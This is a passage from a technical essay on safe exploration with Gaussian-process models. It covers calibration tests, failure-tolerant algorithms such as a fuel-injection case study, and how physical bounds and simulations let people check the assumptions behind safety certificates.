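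Graziani and Ngom look for such mixtures by separating the errors into independent components and checking whether their probabilities are evenly spread. This check also rejected the squared exponential kernel and accepted the Matérn 2.5 kernel. The choice of test also matters. In an experiment in *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025), an older family of tests detected a miscalibrated model more often than the paper's new tests when samples were few, although the set-up favoured the older tests.

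*Simulation-based calibration* tests a learning procedure without examining the real machine. It draws artificial data from an assumed model and checks whether the procedure recovers the truth as often as it should. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for strong calibration. The test can reveal a mistake in the calculations, but if the real function does not resemble the simulated ones, the procedure can pass and still give wrong intervals.

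A test on real data is informative only about places like those the data came from. Graziani and Ngom write that the guarantees are "limited to the type and input-space distribution of the held-out data". The argument about two worlds implies that if all the data come from inside the safe set and the model is wrong only outside it, the test rejects the model only as often as it would reject a correct one.

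Engineers also need a rule for what to do when a test fails. Graziani and Ngom faced this problem with an algorithm that searches for manufacturing settings. It needed 136 rounds to find a known solution because its kernel was poor. They changed the algorithm to add a new term to the kernel and refit the model after repeated test failures, and it then needed 18 rounds. In SafeOpt, the same repair would change the safety certificate and might enlarge the certified safe set just after the model had failed. A more cautious rule would shrink the set or stop the run after a failed test, and would never enlarge the set because a test passed.

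### What it costs to rely less on the model

LoSBO bases safety only on a slope limit and a noise bound. As a result, it has no proof that it will find the best reachable setting, and the two bounds still have the same problem as before.

Model update learning permits only actions that are safe under every candidate model. This restriction makes the system move more slowly and prevents it from ever running some tests. The system also loses its safety guarantee if the true model is not one of the candidates.

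A system can instead act on its model and retreat when a check fails. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) cites the quadrotor's retreat from the fan as evidence that this works on a real vehicle. But the vehicle needs somewhere to retreat to and enough time to get there. Fisac and colleagues warn that if a system reacts too late, it can enter a region where the model is consistently wrong and lose all its guarantees.

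Engineers can accept a certain rate of failures where the consequences are tolerable. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024), the corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, took this approach with a high-pressure fuel injection system. Its algorithm learned how the pressure responds to engine speed and a control signal by changing both gradually in short ramps. It could run a ramp if the probability of staying safe, calculated from the GP, was more than $1-\alpha$.

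Their theorem limits the probability of any failure in $N$ ramps to $\delta$ if $\alpha=\delta/N$. For 250 ramps and a total risk of 5%, $\alpha$ must be 0.0002. When they compared their algorithm with random exploration on the injection system, they used an $\alpha$ of at least 0.5, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the GP's uncertainty estimates are correct, so if the model is wrong, the accepted failure rate would be wrong too. SAFE-BOCP avoids that dependence by counting actual violations, but these must occur before it can count them.

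Fiedler and colleagues distinguish failures that could destroy a machine or harm a patient from crashes that only mean a robot has to repeat a run. When a crash only means repeating a run, accepting a few crashes permits bolder exploration and may lead to a better result. For these tasks, they recommend algorithms designed to learn from crashes rather than SafeOpt.

The injection system could tolerate a high $\alpha$ because it interrupted a ramp when the pressure exceeded its limit of 18 MPa. This protection worked whether or not the GP was right, so the algorithm could discover that a ramp was unsafe without wrecking the equipment.

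Such a cut-off also relies on assumptions. If the pressure can rise by 20 MPa per second and the cut-off takes 0.05 seconds to take effect, the pressure can rise by another 1 MPa in that time, so the cut-off has to trigger at 17 MPa to keep the pressure from exceeding 18 MPa. The 20 MPa per second is again a slope limit. But an engineer can measure the reaction time at low pressure, where nothing can break, and can fit a mechanical relief valve in case the electronics fail. Nets, tethers and padded walls protect robots in a similar way, but they can't protect a car on a public road.

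The argument treats $f$ and $g$ as identical because safe probes give the same results in both worlds, but outside evidence from a survey, a camera or a test on a spare part might distinguish them without an unsafe trial. A person watching the cart might also see the oil at position 3, but human supervision has limits. Someone who needs half a second to react to a quadrotor falling at 2 m/s will let it drop at least another metre, and hardly anyone stays attentive through hours of uneventful trials.

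Simulators and physical calculations can provide evidence before the first trial. Stenger and colleagues describe how engineers can build a fast, rough simulation into the statistical model, use stability margins from an analytical model as constraints, and use any available model to choose the starting controller. For robots with a known structure, Yang and colleagues suggest simulating many combinations of mass, friction and damping, over ranges wide enough to include the real machine. Simulating such wide ranges makes the starting model more cautious and can leave less room to explore.

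A simulation helps to test a model only to the extent that its errors are independent of the model's. If both use the same equations and leave out friction, they will agree and both be wrong. Prebet and colleagues learned a lot from their highway simulator because other people had written it and it didn't follow their model.

### Whether the circle matters

A critic could reply that these limits are not specific to safe exploration, because every safety argument has premises. The calculation for a bridge assumes a certain strength of steel, and people don't usually call it circular.

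This is correct but incomplete. Every method in the table relies on assumptions, and the step-size rule shows that testing one assumption safely requires another. Requiring the system to verify everything by itself would rule out all exploration, including safe exploration.

A bridge builder can send a sample of the steel to a laboratory, where someone pulls it until it breaks. This tests the steel under worse conditions than the bridge should ever meet, without putting anyone on the bridge at risk. Similarly, an assumption about what lies beyond the certified safe set is much less worrying if people can check it without using the machine it is supposed to protect.

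By that standard, the assumptions in the table differ greatly. A bound on the RKHS norm is among the hardest to check, whereas a slope limit can come from physics or a detailed simulation, as Fiedler and colleagues point out. A railway surveyor can measure how quickly the slope of a track changes. A mechanic can test brakes at high speed on a roller bench to see whether they fade above 22 m/s. No comparable measurement shows that a list of candidate models is complete.

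An assumption that is easy to check can still be false, and experts can agree on a slope limit that is too low. Fiedler and colleagues leave practitioners to judge in each case whether LoSBO's assumptions are reasonable. But other people can dispute a limit stated in metres or degrees and measure it themselves.
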